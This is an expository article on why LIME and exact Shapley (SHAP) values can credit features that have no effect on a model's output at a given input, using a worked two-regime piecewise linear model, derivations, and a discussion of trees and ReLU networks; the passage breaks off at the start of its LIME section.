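# Why LIME and Local Shapley Values credit features that do not affect the output

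## How LIME and Shapley values score features, and what "no effect" can mean

Local feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a number. The attribution method scores each feature for its contribution to that number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the user's question as which features mattered and by how much. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset, whereas a local one, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026), clarifies why the model produced a particular output for a particular case. People use these scores when they cannot read the reasons directly from the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens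 of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists feature scores among the common forms of after-the-fact explanation and warns that such explanations can mislead.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which estimates what are now often called Local Shapley Values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe both methods as widely used but object that each can give a non-zero score to a feature that has no effect on the model's output near the input in question. This can happen even when the features are independent and the scores are computed exactly from the defining formula, with no sampling or approximation error.

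To judge whether this is a fault, we need the exact definition of each score and one fixed meaning for "no effect", which has at least six meanings in this literature.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. A group $S$ of players can earn a payoff $v(S)$ without the others. If the players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when that player joins. The player's Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible joining orders.

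Two players, A and B, earn 50 together. Alone, A earns 10 and B earns 20, and an empty group earns nothing. If A joins first, A gets 10 and B gets the remaining 40. If B joins first, B gets 20 and A gets 30. Averaging over the two orders gives A 20 and B 30, which add up to the 50 they earned.

With $p$ players there are $p!$ orders, but a player's marginal contribution depends only on who has already joined, whatever order they came in. Exactly the group $S$ precedes player $i$ in $|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!$ of the orders, so the average becomes

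$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. With six players, the empty group has a weight of 1/6 and so does the group of all five others, while each group of two or three has a weight of only 1/60. There are more groups of middling size, though, and each size from zero to five ends up with the same total weight, 1/6. So only a sixth of the average comes from comparisons in which all five other players are already in the room.

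### From players to features: the value function

To turn this into an attribution, Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players. The payoff $v(S)$ is the expected output of the model $f$ when the features in $S$ are fixed at their values in the input $x$. So $v(N)$, with every feature fixed, is the prediction $f(x)$, and $v(\emptyset)$, with none fixed, is the model's average output, which they call the base value. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.

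Something still has to fill the places of the features outside $S$, and there are two standard choices:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The marginal value function draws their values from a reference distribution (also called background data), ignoring the values of the features in $S$. The conditional value function draws them from their distribution given those values. Suppose the features are height and weight, and $S$ contains only height, which is two metres. The marginal version may pair that height with a small child's weight, while the conditional version draws only from the weights of people who are two metres tall.

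Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, then assume independence and use the marginal version to make it computable. If the features are independent, the two versions are equal, because learning $X_S$ does not change the distribution of $X_{\bar S}$. This presumes that the reference distribution is the distribution of the data. Choosing another background sample changes the marginal version but not the conditional one. Without independence, the two generally differ, and the conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

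Sarpong and Commey add a single-reference version, which takes all the absent values from one fixed baseline input. They think the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Amoukou and Brunel assume that features are independent because this removes most of that choice from the argument about inactive features.

### Four axioms, and what the null-player axiom covers

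Much of the appeal of Shapley values lies in a uniqueness result: given $v$, no other rule satisfies four axioms together. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, state them as follows. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that contribute identically to $v$. Linearity requires the scores to be linear in $v$, so that the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. The null-player axiom is the one that bears on features without effect:

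$$\text{if } v(S\cup\{j\})=v(S)\text{ for every } S,\text{ then } \phi_j=0.$$

The condition must hold for every $S$, including groups in which most of the other features are absent and therefore range over the whole reference distribution. A never-used feature, one that the output doesn't depend on anywhere in the input space, meets this condition under the marginal value function, because replacing its value with a random draw doesn't change the output, whatever values the other features take. A locally inactive feature doesn't affect the output near the input being explained but may affect it in other regions, and for some groups $S$ the absent features take values there. The axiom gives no guarantee about such a feature, so exact Shapley values can credit it.

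The axiom also applies in only one direction, as Raskutti and colleagues point out. A feature can contribute to the output and still score zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose the model is $f=X_1-4X_1X_2$, with both features independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the input is $x_1=0.6$, $x_2=0.5$. The average output is 0. Fixing $X_1$ alone raises the expected output to 0.6, fixing $X_2$ alone leaves it at 0, and fixing both gives $-0.6$. So $X_1$ contributes $+0.6$ when it joins first and $-0.6$ when it joins second. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero, even though changing $X_1$ at this input changes the output.

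Whether a feature is a null player depends on the input as well as on the model. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score of feature $i$ as $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. An applicant whose income is exactly average gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model relies on it, because fixing income at its mean doesn't change any expected output. Income is therefore a null player in that applicant's game, even though changing it would change the model's output.

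### Why "missingness" is a different condition

Lundberg and Lee characterise their scores by three properties of their own: local accuracy (the efficiency axiom in another form), consistency and missingness. The last of these sounds like the null-player axiom, and it is easy to take it for that. It concerns features that are absent from the input. Their set-up recodes the input as a string $x'$ of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that is present, and the condition reads

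$$x'_i=0\;\Rightarrow\;\phi_i=0.$$

In a text model whose features are words, this condition means that a word absent from the document gets no score. In an ordinary table of numbers, every feature of the row has a value, so every $x'_i$ equals one and the condition never applies.

Lundberg and Lee needed missingness to extend the Shapley uniqueness proof to their class of methods, and they note that the existing methods in the class, including LIME, already satisfied it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) likewise treats it as a property of all earlier local methods known to its authors. Missingness is sometimes confused with the null-player condition. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), for example, gives the name "missingness" to the null-player condition. Someone who learned the term there could mistakenly conclude that LIME, which satisfies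 missingness, also obeys the null-player axiom. SHAP does obey the axiom, but for a reason unrelated to missingness. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences, so it is zero when every difference is zero.

### LIME in four steps

LIME instead relies on the idea that a complicated model may be roughly linear near a single input, and a linear model is easy to interpret. The procedure has four steps.

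1. Perturb. Generate many artificial inputs. In the version for tables that Amoukou and Brunel describe, LIME draws each feature separately from that feature's own distribution in the data. For text it deletes words; for images it replaces patches with the average of their surroundings.
2. Query. Run the model $f$ on every artificial input and record the outputs.
3. Weight. Give each artificial input $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that falls as its distance from the original input $x$ grows. The usual choice is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, and its width is a setting that somebody has to pick.
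4. Fit. Find the linear model $g$ that best matches the recorded outputs, with errors at nearby points counting for more.

In symbols, LIME minimises

$$\sum_{z}\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2\,\pi_x(z)+\Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

LIME coefficients and Shapley values measure slightly different things, even when the model is linear. In that case, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, a 2020 result by Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg that Amoukou and Brunel report. A feature's Shapley value is its slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. Higgs and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, which is how the output responds to small changes in an input, from attribution in the narrower sense, which is how much each input contributed to the output. By that distinction, LIME's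 coefficients for tabular data are closer to sensitivities, whereas SHAP values are contributions. If a feature's coefficient in a linear model is zero, however, both methods give it a score of zero.

The arithmetic of the two is closer than the ideas behind them. Lundberg and Lee proved that the LIME regression, run on the ones and zeros of the recoded input, returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the penalty and uses a particular set of weights. With $M$ features, an artificial input that keeps $s$ of the original values gets the weight

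$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

For six features this comes to 1/6 when $s=1$ or $5$, 1/24 when $s=2$ or $4$, and 1/36 when $s=3$. An artificial input that keeps one of the six original values therefore gets the same weight as one that keeps five, so the weight is a poor measure of closeness to the original input. LIME's own weights decline with distance, but they were chosen by rule of thumb, and with those weights the regression does not return Shapley values.

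### Six senses of "no effect"

Raskutti and colleagues clarify the vocabulary by borrowing the null hypothesis from statistics. For each notion of relevance, they define a matching null that states precisely what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. The definitions in the table below are theirs, as are some of the examples. $Y$ is the outcome that the model predicts.

| Sense | What has to hold for feature $j$ | Example of a feature that qualifies |
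|---|---|---|
| Globally functionally null | $f$ does not depend on $x_j$ anywhere | $X_2$ in $f(X_1,X_2)=3X_1$ |
| Locally functionally null at $x$ | $f$ does not depend on $x_j$ within some neighbourhood of $x$ | $X_1$ in $f=\max(0,X_1)$, at $x_1=-1$ |
| Pointwise functionally null at $x$ | The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is zero at $x$ | $X_1$ in $f=X_1^2$, at $x_1=0$ |
| Marginally statistically null | $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ | One of two fair coins, when $Y$ records whether they differ |
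| Conditionally statistically null | $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given all the other features | $X_1$ in $Y=\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$, when $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$ |
| Risk-null | Leaving $X_j$ out does not raise the lowest expected loss that a given class of models can reach | A feature that changes only the spread of $Y$, when the loss is squared error |

The functional senses of "no effect" depend only on $f$, not on a data distribution. If $f$ is smooth enough, a globally null feature is also locally null, and a locally null feature is also pointwise null. The converses are false. For $\max(0,X_1)$ at $x_1=-1$, the feature is locally null but not globally null, because the function is flat there but rises past zero. For $X_1^2$ at $x_1=0$, it is pointwise null but not locally null, because the slope is zero but any move away from that point changes the output. From here on, "never-used"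 means globally null, and "locally inactive" means locally null but not globally null.

Whether a feature is a statistical or risk null depends on the population. LOCO (Leave Out COvariates) measures a feature's importance as the loss of predictive accuracy when one removes it, and in the population this loss is zero exactly when the feature is risk-null. A feature can be null in one of these senses without being functionally null. Each coin by itself carries no information about $Y$, though the rule for computing $Y$ uses both. Similarly, the formula uses the copied feature even though it adds no information beyond the feature it duplicates.

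Raskutti and colleagues prove that two of these senses, global functional nulls and conditional statistical nulls, pick out the same features when the outcome is an exact function of the features, no feature is redundant given the rest, and some regularity conditions hold. But none of the statistical or risk definitions refers to a particular input $x$, so they can distinguish a feature that is never used but not one that matters in general and has no effect at $x$. The dispute over LIME and Shapley values concerns this second kind of feature.

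### The two-regime model and the no-credit criterion

Amoukou and Brunel work with an example small enough to check by hand. Six independent features are each uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the output is

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0,\\[2pt] X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0.\end{cases}$$

$X_6$ acts as a switch between two simple sums, and $X_5$ appears in neither.

Suppose we want to explain an input with $x_6=-0.5$. The output there is $x_1+x_2$, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are active. $X_5$ is never used. $X_3$ and $X_4$ are locally inactive because moving either of them anywhere between $-1$ and $1$ does not change the prediction at this input, although together they would fully determine the output if the switch were in its other position.

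A small change to $X_6$ does not affect the output, so by the neighbourhood definition it too is locally null at this input. But moving it by more than 0.5 changes the output from $x_1+x_2$ to $x_3+x_4$, so most people would want an explanation to mention it. Amoukou and Brunel leave $X_6$ out when they score methods on this model, because a feature that defines the regions may also count as globally important. The argument about inactive features in this model therefore concerns $X_3$ and $X_4$.

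A feature can be null in one population sense but not in another. If $Y$ is the output itself, $X_6$ is marginally null, because $X_1+X_2$ and $X_3+X_4$ have the same distribution and the position of the switch alone gives no information about the output. $X_3$ is not null in any of the population senses. Amoukou and Brunel calculate that losing $X_3$ raises the mean squared error by 1/3 in the regime that uses it and by nothing in the other, which averages to 1/6. Only $X_5$ is null under all six definitions.

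Their criterion is that a sound local attribution should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the model's output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. The condition on statistical dependence avoids an older dispute over whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. Someone who prefers the conditional value function may credit a feature correlated with an influential one without violating the criterion. When all the features are independent, this exemption never applies, so whether a feature may receive credit depends only on how "influences" is defined.

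Amoukou and Brunel illustrate their criterion with a feature that has a zero coefficient in a linear model. This example fits two readings of "influences", because a linear model has the same coefficients everywhere, so a feature with no effect at one input has no effect at any input. In the two-regime model, the two readings give different results. If "influences" means "influences somewhere", the criterion requires a zero only for $X_5$, and exact Shapley values satisfy it because $X_5$ is a null player. If it means "influences at this input", $X_3$ and $X_4$ must get zero as well. Amoukou and Brunel clearly intend the local reading. For piecewise linear models, they define the truly active features as those with non-zero coefficients in the region that contains the input, and in one derivation for the two-regime model they list $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ together as "inactive". The null-player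 axiom guarantees a zero only for $X_5$, so the objection to Shapley values depends on showing that a local attribution should also give $X_3$ and $X_4$ zero.

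## Shapley values credit features that are inactive at the input

In the two-regime model, the null-player axiom guarantees that $X_5$ gets zero, but it doesn't determine what $X_3$ and $X_4$ get when the switch $X_6$ is negative. Amoukou and Brunel argue that exact Shapley values credit both features because they average over every group $S$ of the other features. They see no strong justification for including every group. Some groups predict the output poorly, so comparisons with them add noise. Averaging also makes the score less local, because when $S$ leaves out $X_6$, the value function allows either position of the switch, and the regime that doesn't apply to this input affects the score.

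They also object to the local payoff. Global sensitivity analysis, which studies a model over its whole input space, has a Shapley value whose payoff is the share of the output's variance that the features in $S$ explain. That payoff is never negative and never falls when a feature joins, so a higher value means that $S$ predicts better. The local payoff is an expected output, which can rise or fall as features join, and a higher value doesn't mean that $S$ matters more for this prediction.

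Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) had already made the argument about averaging in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, using a nearly identical model in which $X_5$ is the switch and the features are Gaussian. They concluded that Shapley explanations are global rather than local, even for models this simple.

### Deriving the scores

The two-regime model is simple enough that no computer is needed. Take any input with $x_6<0$. Every feature has mean zero, so an absent feature adds nothing on average to a sum in which it appears. The only complication is the switch. If $X_6$ is in $S$, the model is certainly in the regime $X_1+X_2$. If $X_6$ is absent, each regime has probability one half. Hence

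$$v(S)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{i\in S\cap\{1,2\}}x_i & \text{if } 6\in S,\\[10pt] \displaystyle\tfrac12\sum_{i\in S\cap\{1,2,3,4\}}x_i & \text{if } 6\notin S.\end{cases}$$

When $X_3$ joins before $X_6$, it changes $v$ by $x_3/2$. When it joins after $X_6$, it changes nothing. In a random joining order $X_3$ comes before $X_6$ half the time, and the positions of the other four features make no difference, so

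$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{x_3}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac{x_3}{4}.$$

The same reasoning gives $\phi_4=x_4/4$. An active feature such as $X_1$ adds $x_1/2$ if it joins before the switch and $x_1$ if it joins after, which averages to $3x_1/4$.

When the switch itself joins, it settles which regime applies. For each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ already in the group, the payoff gains the half of its value that was missing. For each of $X_3$ and $X_4$ already there, the payoff loses the half that it had wrongly included. Each of the four is in the group half the time, which gives

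$$\phi_6=\tfrac14\,(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4).$$

$X_5$ never changes $v$ and gets zero. The six scores add up to $x_1+x_2$, as efficiency requires, because the base value is zero.

### A worked input

Take the input $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.4,\ -0.3)$. The output is $0.2+0.1=0.3$.

| Feature | Value | Role at this input | Formula for the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.2 | active | $3x_1/4$ | 0.15 |
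| $X_2$ | 0.1 | active | $3x_2/4$ | 0.075 |
| $X_3$ | 0.9 | locally inactive | $x_3/4$ | 0.225 |
| $X_4$ | 0.8 | locally inactive | $x_4/4$ | 0.2 |
| $X_5$ | 0.4 | never used | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | −0.3 | switch | $(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)/4$ | −0.35 |

Both inactive features score higher than both active ones. Calculating over all 64 groups of features would give exactly these scores, so more sampling can't correct them.

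Suppose $x_3$ changes from 0.9 to −0.9. The prediction stays at 0.3, but the score of $X_3$ changes from 0.225 to −0.225, and the score of the switch changes from −0.35 to 0.1 so that the total stays the same. A user comparing the two inputs would see different explanations of the same prediction, even though the inputs differ only in a feature that has no effect on either prediction.

The same input illustrates the complaint about groups that predict poorly. With no features fixed, the expected output is 0, which misses the prediction by 0.3. With $X_3$ and $X_4$ fixed, the expected output is half of 1.7, or 0.85, which misses by 0.55. Fixing these two features without the switch makes the estimate worse, but the Shapley average still counts what each adds to the expected output.

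An inactive feature outranks an active one when its absolute value is more than three times the active one's, which happens at 1 input in 6 for any given pair. Leaving the switch aside, at least one inactive feature outranks at least one active feature at 7 inputs in 18, or about 39%. Both inactive features outrank both active ones, as they do at this input, at only 1 input in 54. But $x_3$ receives some credit at almost every input, since $x_3/4$ is zero only when $x_3$ is zero.

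### How much credit the other regime adds

The factor of one quarter comes from the even split between the regimes. Suppose instead that the regime the input is not in has probability $q$. Let a feature have coefficient $a$ in the input's own regime and $a'$ in the other one. Joining before the switch, the feature adds $\bigl[(1-q)a+qa'\bigr](x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Joining after it, the feature adds $a(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$. The average is

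$$\phi_i=\Bigl[\bigl(1-\tfrac q2\bigr)a+\tfrac q2\,a'\Bigr]\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

The score therefore mixes two slopes, with a weight of $q/2$ on the slope from the regime that doesn't apply. An inactive feature has $a=0$, so if $a'=1$, as for $X_3$, its credit is $\tfrac q2(x_3-\mathbb{E}[X_3])$.

Amoukou and Brunel give this credit as a constant times $a_3(x_3-\mathbb{E}[X_3])$ and report only that the constant is proportional to the probability of the other regime. Amoukou and colleagues write the constant out as a sum over groups of features. The sum simplifies, because

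$$\frac1p\sum_{s=0}^{p-2}\binom{p-2}{s}\binom{p-1}{s}^{-1}=\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{s=0}^{p-2}(p-1-s)=\frac12,$$

so the constant is $q/2$ whatever the number of features $p$. Adding a hundred never-used features to the model would not dilute the credit to $X_3$.

The problem is worst for inputs in an uncommon regime. If 99% of the population is in the other regime, the weights on the two slopes are 0.505 and 0.495. So if a model applies a different rule to a small group of applicants, the Shapley values for an applicant in that group depend almost equally on the group's rule and the rule for everyone else.

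An inactive feature gets less credit when more switches control it. Suppose $X_3$ matters only when $d$ switches are all on, each is on half the time, and all are off at this input. Then $X_3$ changes $v$ only if it joins before all of them, which has probability $1/(d+1)$, and the change is $x_3/2^d$. Its score is $x_3/4$ with one switch, $x_3/12$ with two and $x_3/32$ with three. However, a model with more switches also has more regimes, and a feature's credit is summed over all the regimes in which it is active.

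The probability $q$ comes from the reference distribution. If every reference row had $x_6\le 0$, both $q$ and the credit would be zero. Defenders of Shapley values can therefore describe the credit as a legitimate comparison with the reference population.

### The credit as half of an interaction

A feature's Shapley value can also be derived by decomposing the model, without using joining orders. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) split a model into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction term for each group of features. They prove that, under the marginal value function, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in: half of each two-way term, a third of each three-way term, and so on. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the same equal division.

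For the two-regime model, let $s=\tfrac12$ when $X_6\le 0$ and $s=-\tfrac12$ when $X_6>0$. Then

$$f(X)=\tfrac12(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+s\,(X_1+X_2-X_3-X_4).$$

With the switch negative, $X_3$ has a main effect of $x_3/2$ and an interaction with $X_6$ of $-x_3/2$. These cancel in the output, so $X_3$ is inactive here. But Shapley values give $X_3$ the whole main effect and only half of the interaction. At the worked input, the main effect is 0.45 and the interaction is −0.45, so $X_3$ gets a score of $0.45-0.225=0.225$. The other half of the interaction, −0.225, goes to $X_6$.

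This also explains the switch's large negative score of −0.35. Its interactions with $X_3$ and $X_4$ contribute −0.425, and those with $X_1$ and $X_2$ contribute 0.075. One can read the score as a quarter of the difference between the prediction, 0.3, and the 1.7 that the model would return if $X_6$ were positive.

Splitting interactions evenly can also understate an active feature's effect. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives an example where a feature's true slope is 3 in one region and −3 in another. Shapley values calculated over the whole input space give it slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, and the feature that separates the regions receives the other half of the effect. In the two-regime model, $X_1$ loses a quarter of its contribution for the same reason.

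### The theorem for piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel generalise the example to any model that is linear within each of a finite number of boxes. A box, or hyperrectangle, is a region defined by one interval per feature, such as "income between 20,000 and 40,000 and age over 30". Their Theorem 2.1 takes $m$ disjoint boxes $A_1,\dots,A_m$ that fill the input space. In box $k$ feature $i$ lies in the interval $A_{i,k}$, and the model there is

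$$f_k(X)=\sum_i a_{i,k}X_i+b_k.$$

The features are independent. Write $p_{i,k}$ for the probability that $X_i$ falls in $A_{i,k}$, and $\mu_{i,k}$ for its mean when it does. The Shapley value of feature $l$ is then a sum over boxes, $\phi_l=\sum_k\phi_l^k$, with

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_l^k={}&\left(\frac{\mathbb 1[x_l\in A_{l,k}]}{p_{l,k}}-1\right)\sum_{S}w(S)\,v_k(S)\\&+a_{l,k}\,(x_l-\mu_{l,k})\sum_{S}w(S)\,\pi_k(S\cup\{l\}).\end{aligned}$$

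Here $S$ runs over the groups that don't contain $l$, $w(S)$ is the usual Shapley weight, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The term $v_k(S)$ is the part of $v(S)$ that comes from box $k$, and $\pi_k(T)$ is the probability of landing in box $k$ when the features in $T$ keep the input's values and the others vary at random.

The top line is a membership term, which measures how knowing $x_l$ changes the probability that the input is in box $k$. If $x_l$ lies outside the box's interval, the bracket equals −1 and the term subtracts the box's whole expected payoff. If $x_l$ lies inside, the input is more likely to be in the box, so the box's payoff gets more weight. If the box places no restriction on feature $l$, then $p_{l,k}=1$ and the bracket is zero.

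The last line of the equation is a slope term, the product of the feature's coefficient in box $k$, the distance of its value from its mean there, and an averaged probability of landing in the box. For a group $S$, that probability is zero if any feature in $S\cup\{l\}$ has a value outside the box. Otherwise it is the probability that the absent features all land inside, which is the product of their $p_{j,k}$. A box that doesn't contain the input can therefore still contribute, through groups $S$ for which every feature in $S\cup\{l\}$ has a value inside the box.

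In the two-regime model, the boxes differ only in their interval for $X_6$. Neither box restricts $X_3$, so the membership term of $X_3$ is zero. The coefficient of $X_3$ is zero in the box with $X_6\le 0$ and one in the box with $X_6>0$. In the second box, groups that contain $X_6$ contribute nothing, while groups without it contribute a probability of $\tfrac12$ and have half the total weight. The score of $X_3$ is therefore $x_3\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=x_3/4$ again. $X_6$ has no slope in either box, so its score comes entirely from the membership terms, which are $(x_1+x_2)/4$ for the box that contains the input and $-(x_3+x_4)/4$ for the other.

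The formula above is the one in the main text of the paper. The last line of the proof in the appendix omits a factor of $1/p_{l,k}$ from the slope term, although the preceding expression includes it. The omission does not affect the two-regime model, but it matters for a feature that helps define a region and also has a slope in that region.

A model with one feature shows that the main-text formula is the correct one. Let $f=\max(0,X_1)$, with $X_1$ uniform on $[-1,1]$. The average output is 0.25, so at $x_1=0.8$ the feature's score must be $0.8-0.25=0.55$. The main-text formula gives 0.25 for membership and 0.3 for slope, which add up to 0.55. The appendix version halves the slope term, so its total is 0.4.

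At $x_1=-0.5$ in the same model, the output is flat and the feature is locally inactive, yet its score is $0-0.25=-0.25$. Any method that satisfies efficiency must give this score, because the scores have to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and there is only one feature. In the two-regime model, scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the active features and zero for the rest would also satisfy efficiency, but the other axioms, applied to this particular $v$, exclude that allocation.

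### Decision trees and ReLU networks

Each leaf of a decision tree is a box-shaped region, which Amoukou and colleagues write as a product of intervals, one per feature. The theorem therefore covers a single tree, and by linearity it also covers random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees.

In an ordinary tree each leaf returns a constant, so all the coefficients $a_{i,k}$ are zero and every feature is locally inactive at any input that doesn't lie on a split. All the credit comes from membership terms. A rule that gives locally inactive features zero credit would therefore give every feature zero at those inputs, leaving the tree's predictions unexplained. So the objection needs some exemption for features that define regions. Amoukou and Brunel make one when they leave $X_6$ out of their scoring.

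They also claim that their result reveals difficulties for ReLU networks, whose units compute $\max(0,z)$, and for continuous piecewise linear functions generally. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear in each, but the boundaries can run at any angle, as the line $x_1+x_2=0$ does for $\max(0,X_1+X_2)$. The proof requires the regions to be boxes, because the chance of landing in a region factors into one probability per feature only when the region is a box.

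A continuous function must take the same value from both sides where two linear pieces meet. If the pieces meet along $x_6=0$, every feature other than $X_6$ must therefore have the same coefficient on both sides, so $X_3$ could not have a slope of zero on one side and one on the other. More generally, a continuous function that is linear on boxes must be a sum of functions of single features, with no interactions. The two-regime model can change the slope of $X_3$ only because it jumps at $x_6=0$, and no ReLU network can reproduce that jump exactly because ReLU networks are continuous.

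The claim about ReLU networks is nevertheless true in substance, and a direct construction shows it. For a large constant $C$, let

$$u=\max(0,\;x_3+1-t)-\max(0,\;1-t),\qquad t=C\max(0,-x_6).$$

This small network returns $x_3$ when $x_6\ge 0$ and zero when $x_6\le -2/C$. Four such networks, with the sign of $x_6$ reversed for $X_1$ and $X_2$, add up to the two-regime model everywhere except in a strip of width $4/C$ around $x_6=0$. With $C=1000$, an input falls in the strip with probability 0.002, and every score at the worked input changes by less than 0.01. $X_3$ still has no effect on the output at that input and still gets a score of about 0.225.

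There is no proven general formula for networks with slanted regions, and so no proven estimate of how much credit inactive features tend to receive in a trained network. Amoukou and Brunel advise caution in extending their results beyond the piecewise linear setting, in particular because a "ground truth explanation" is hard to define there.

### What "globally irrelevant" means in the theorem

The theorem's stated implication, that Shapley values can credit a feature that is both locally and globally irrelevant, is stronger than the example. Amoukou and Brunel call a feature globally important if at least one box restricts it, which means that it helps define a boundary. A "globally irrelevant" feature is therefore only one that defines no boundary, and it can still have a large coefficient in half of the input space. This is why the implication doesn't contradict the null-player axiom,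 as it would if "globally irrelevant" had its ordinary meaning.

Raskutti and colleagues measure global functional relevance by the largest change in output that moving one feature alone can cause, anywhere in the input space. This measure distinguishes $X_3$ from $X_5$, whereas the two classifications in the theorem do not:

| Feature, when $x_6<0$ | Coefficient in the input's region | Helps define a boundary | Largest change in output anywhere | Shapley value |
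|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | no | 2 | $3x_1/4$ |
| $X_3$ | 0 | no | 2 | $x_3/4$ |
| $X_5$ | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | yes | 4 | $(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)/4$ |

If no box restricts a feature, all its membership terms in the formula are zero, and if its coefficient is zero in every box, all its slope terms are zero. A feature that meets both conditions, such as $X_5$, therefore gets exactly zero at every input, as the null-player axiom requires. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the same guarantee for the marginal value function as "uninformativeness".

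Whether a feature defines a boundary also depends on how the model is written. Cutting each box of the two-regime model in half at $x_5=0$ and keeping the same linear formula on both sides would not change the model's output, but $X_5$ would count as globally important. Its Shapley value would still be zero, because the membership terms for the two halves would cancel.

The paper gives the example of a feature with a zero coefficient in a linear model. Shapley values credit such a feature only if that linear model is the piece of a piecewise linear model that contains the input, and the feature has a non-zero coefficient in some other piece. The appendix states more carefully that the score depends on the coefficients of linear models that the prediction doesn't use, and the derivation fully supports this version.

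The combination that the theorem describes cannot occur in ReLU networks. If a feature's coefficient changes between two neighbouring regions of a continuous piecewise linear function, the feature must help define the boundary between them. A feature that is inactive at the input and active elsewhere is therefore always globally important in the theorem's sense. In the network built above, $X_3$ helps define the boundaries inside the narrow strip. Shapley values can still credit features that are inactive at the input of a ReLU network, but those features are not globally irrelevant.

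### Influential features that score zero

The averaging that credits inactive features can also hide active ones, as in the earlier example $f=X_1-4X_1X_2$, where an active feature scored zero. Amoukou and Brunel call this a cancelling effect and attribute it to a local payoff that can fall as well as rise.

The running example can be changed so that the switch $X_6$ gets all the credit and $X_1$ gets none, even at inputs where the output equals $x_1$. Let the output be $X_1$ when $X_6\le 0$ and $-3X_1$ when $X_6>0$, again with independent features uniform on $[-1,1]$, and take any input with $x_6<0$. If $X_1$ joins before the switch, it changes the expected output by $\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac32x_1=-x_1$. If it joins after, it adds $x_1$. Its score is the average of the two, which is zero, and the switch gets the entire $x_1$. In terms of the blended slope, the local slope of $1$ has weight $\tfrac34$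 and the other regime's slope of $-3$ has weight $\tfrac14$, so they cancel.

Hiabu and colleagues explain such a zero through main effects and interactions. Their model is $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where both features are scaled to mean zero and variance one and have a correlation of 0.3. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=-0.7$, the first feature's main effect is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. Changing the feature still changes the output, because the model's slope in $x_1$ at that point is −0.4. Such a zero can also occur when the features are independent, as they were in $X_1-4X_1X_2$.

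In the modified two-regime model, plotting a feature's scores over the whole dataset would expose the problem, because the score of $X_1$ is zero for every input with a negative switch and $-2x_1$ for every input with a positive one. Hiabu and colleagues argue that such a plot still leaves the misleading local value unchanged. A person with $x_6<0$ who receives only the explanation of their own prediction would read that $X_1$ contributed nothing to an output that equals $x_1$.

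## LIME credits inactive features because it samples other regions

Exact Shapley values credit $X_3$ because they average over groups of features that leave out the switch. LIME uses no such groups, but its default version for tabular data also credits $X_3$, which has no effect near the input. Although LIME is meant to fit a linear model near the input, this version draws its artificial inputs from the whole range of the data and gives nearby ones only slightly more weight, so it fits one linear model to both regimes.

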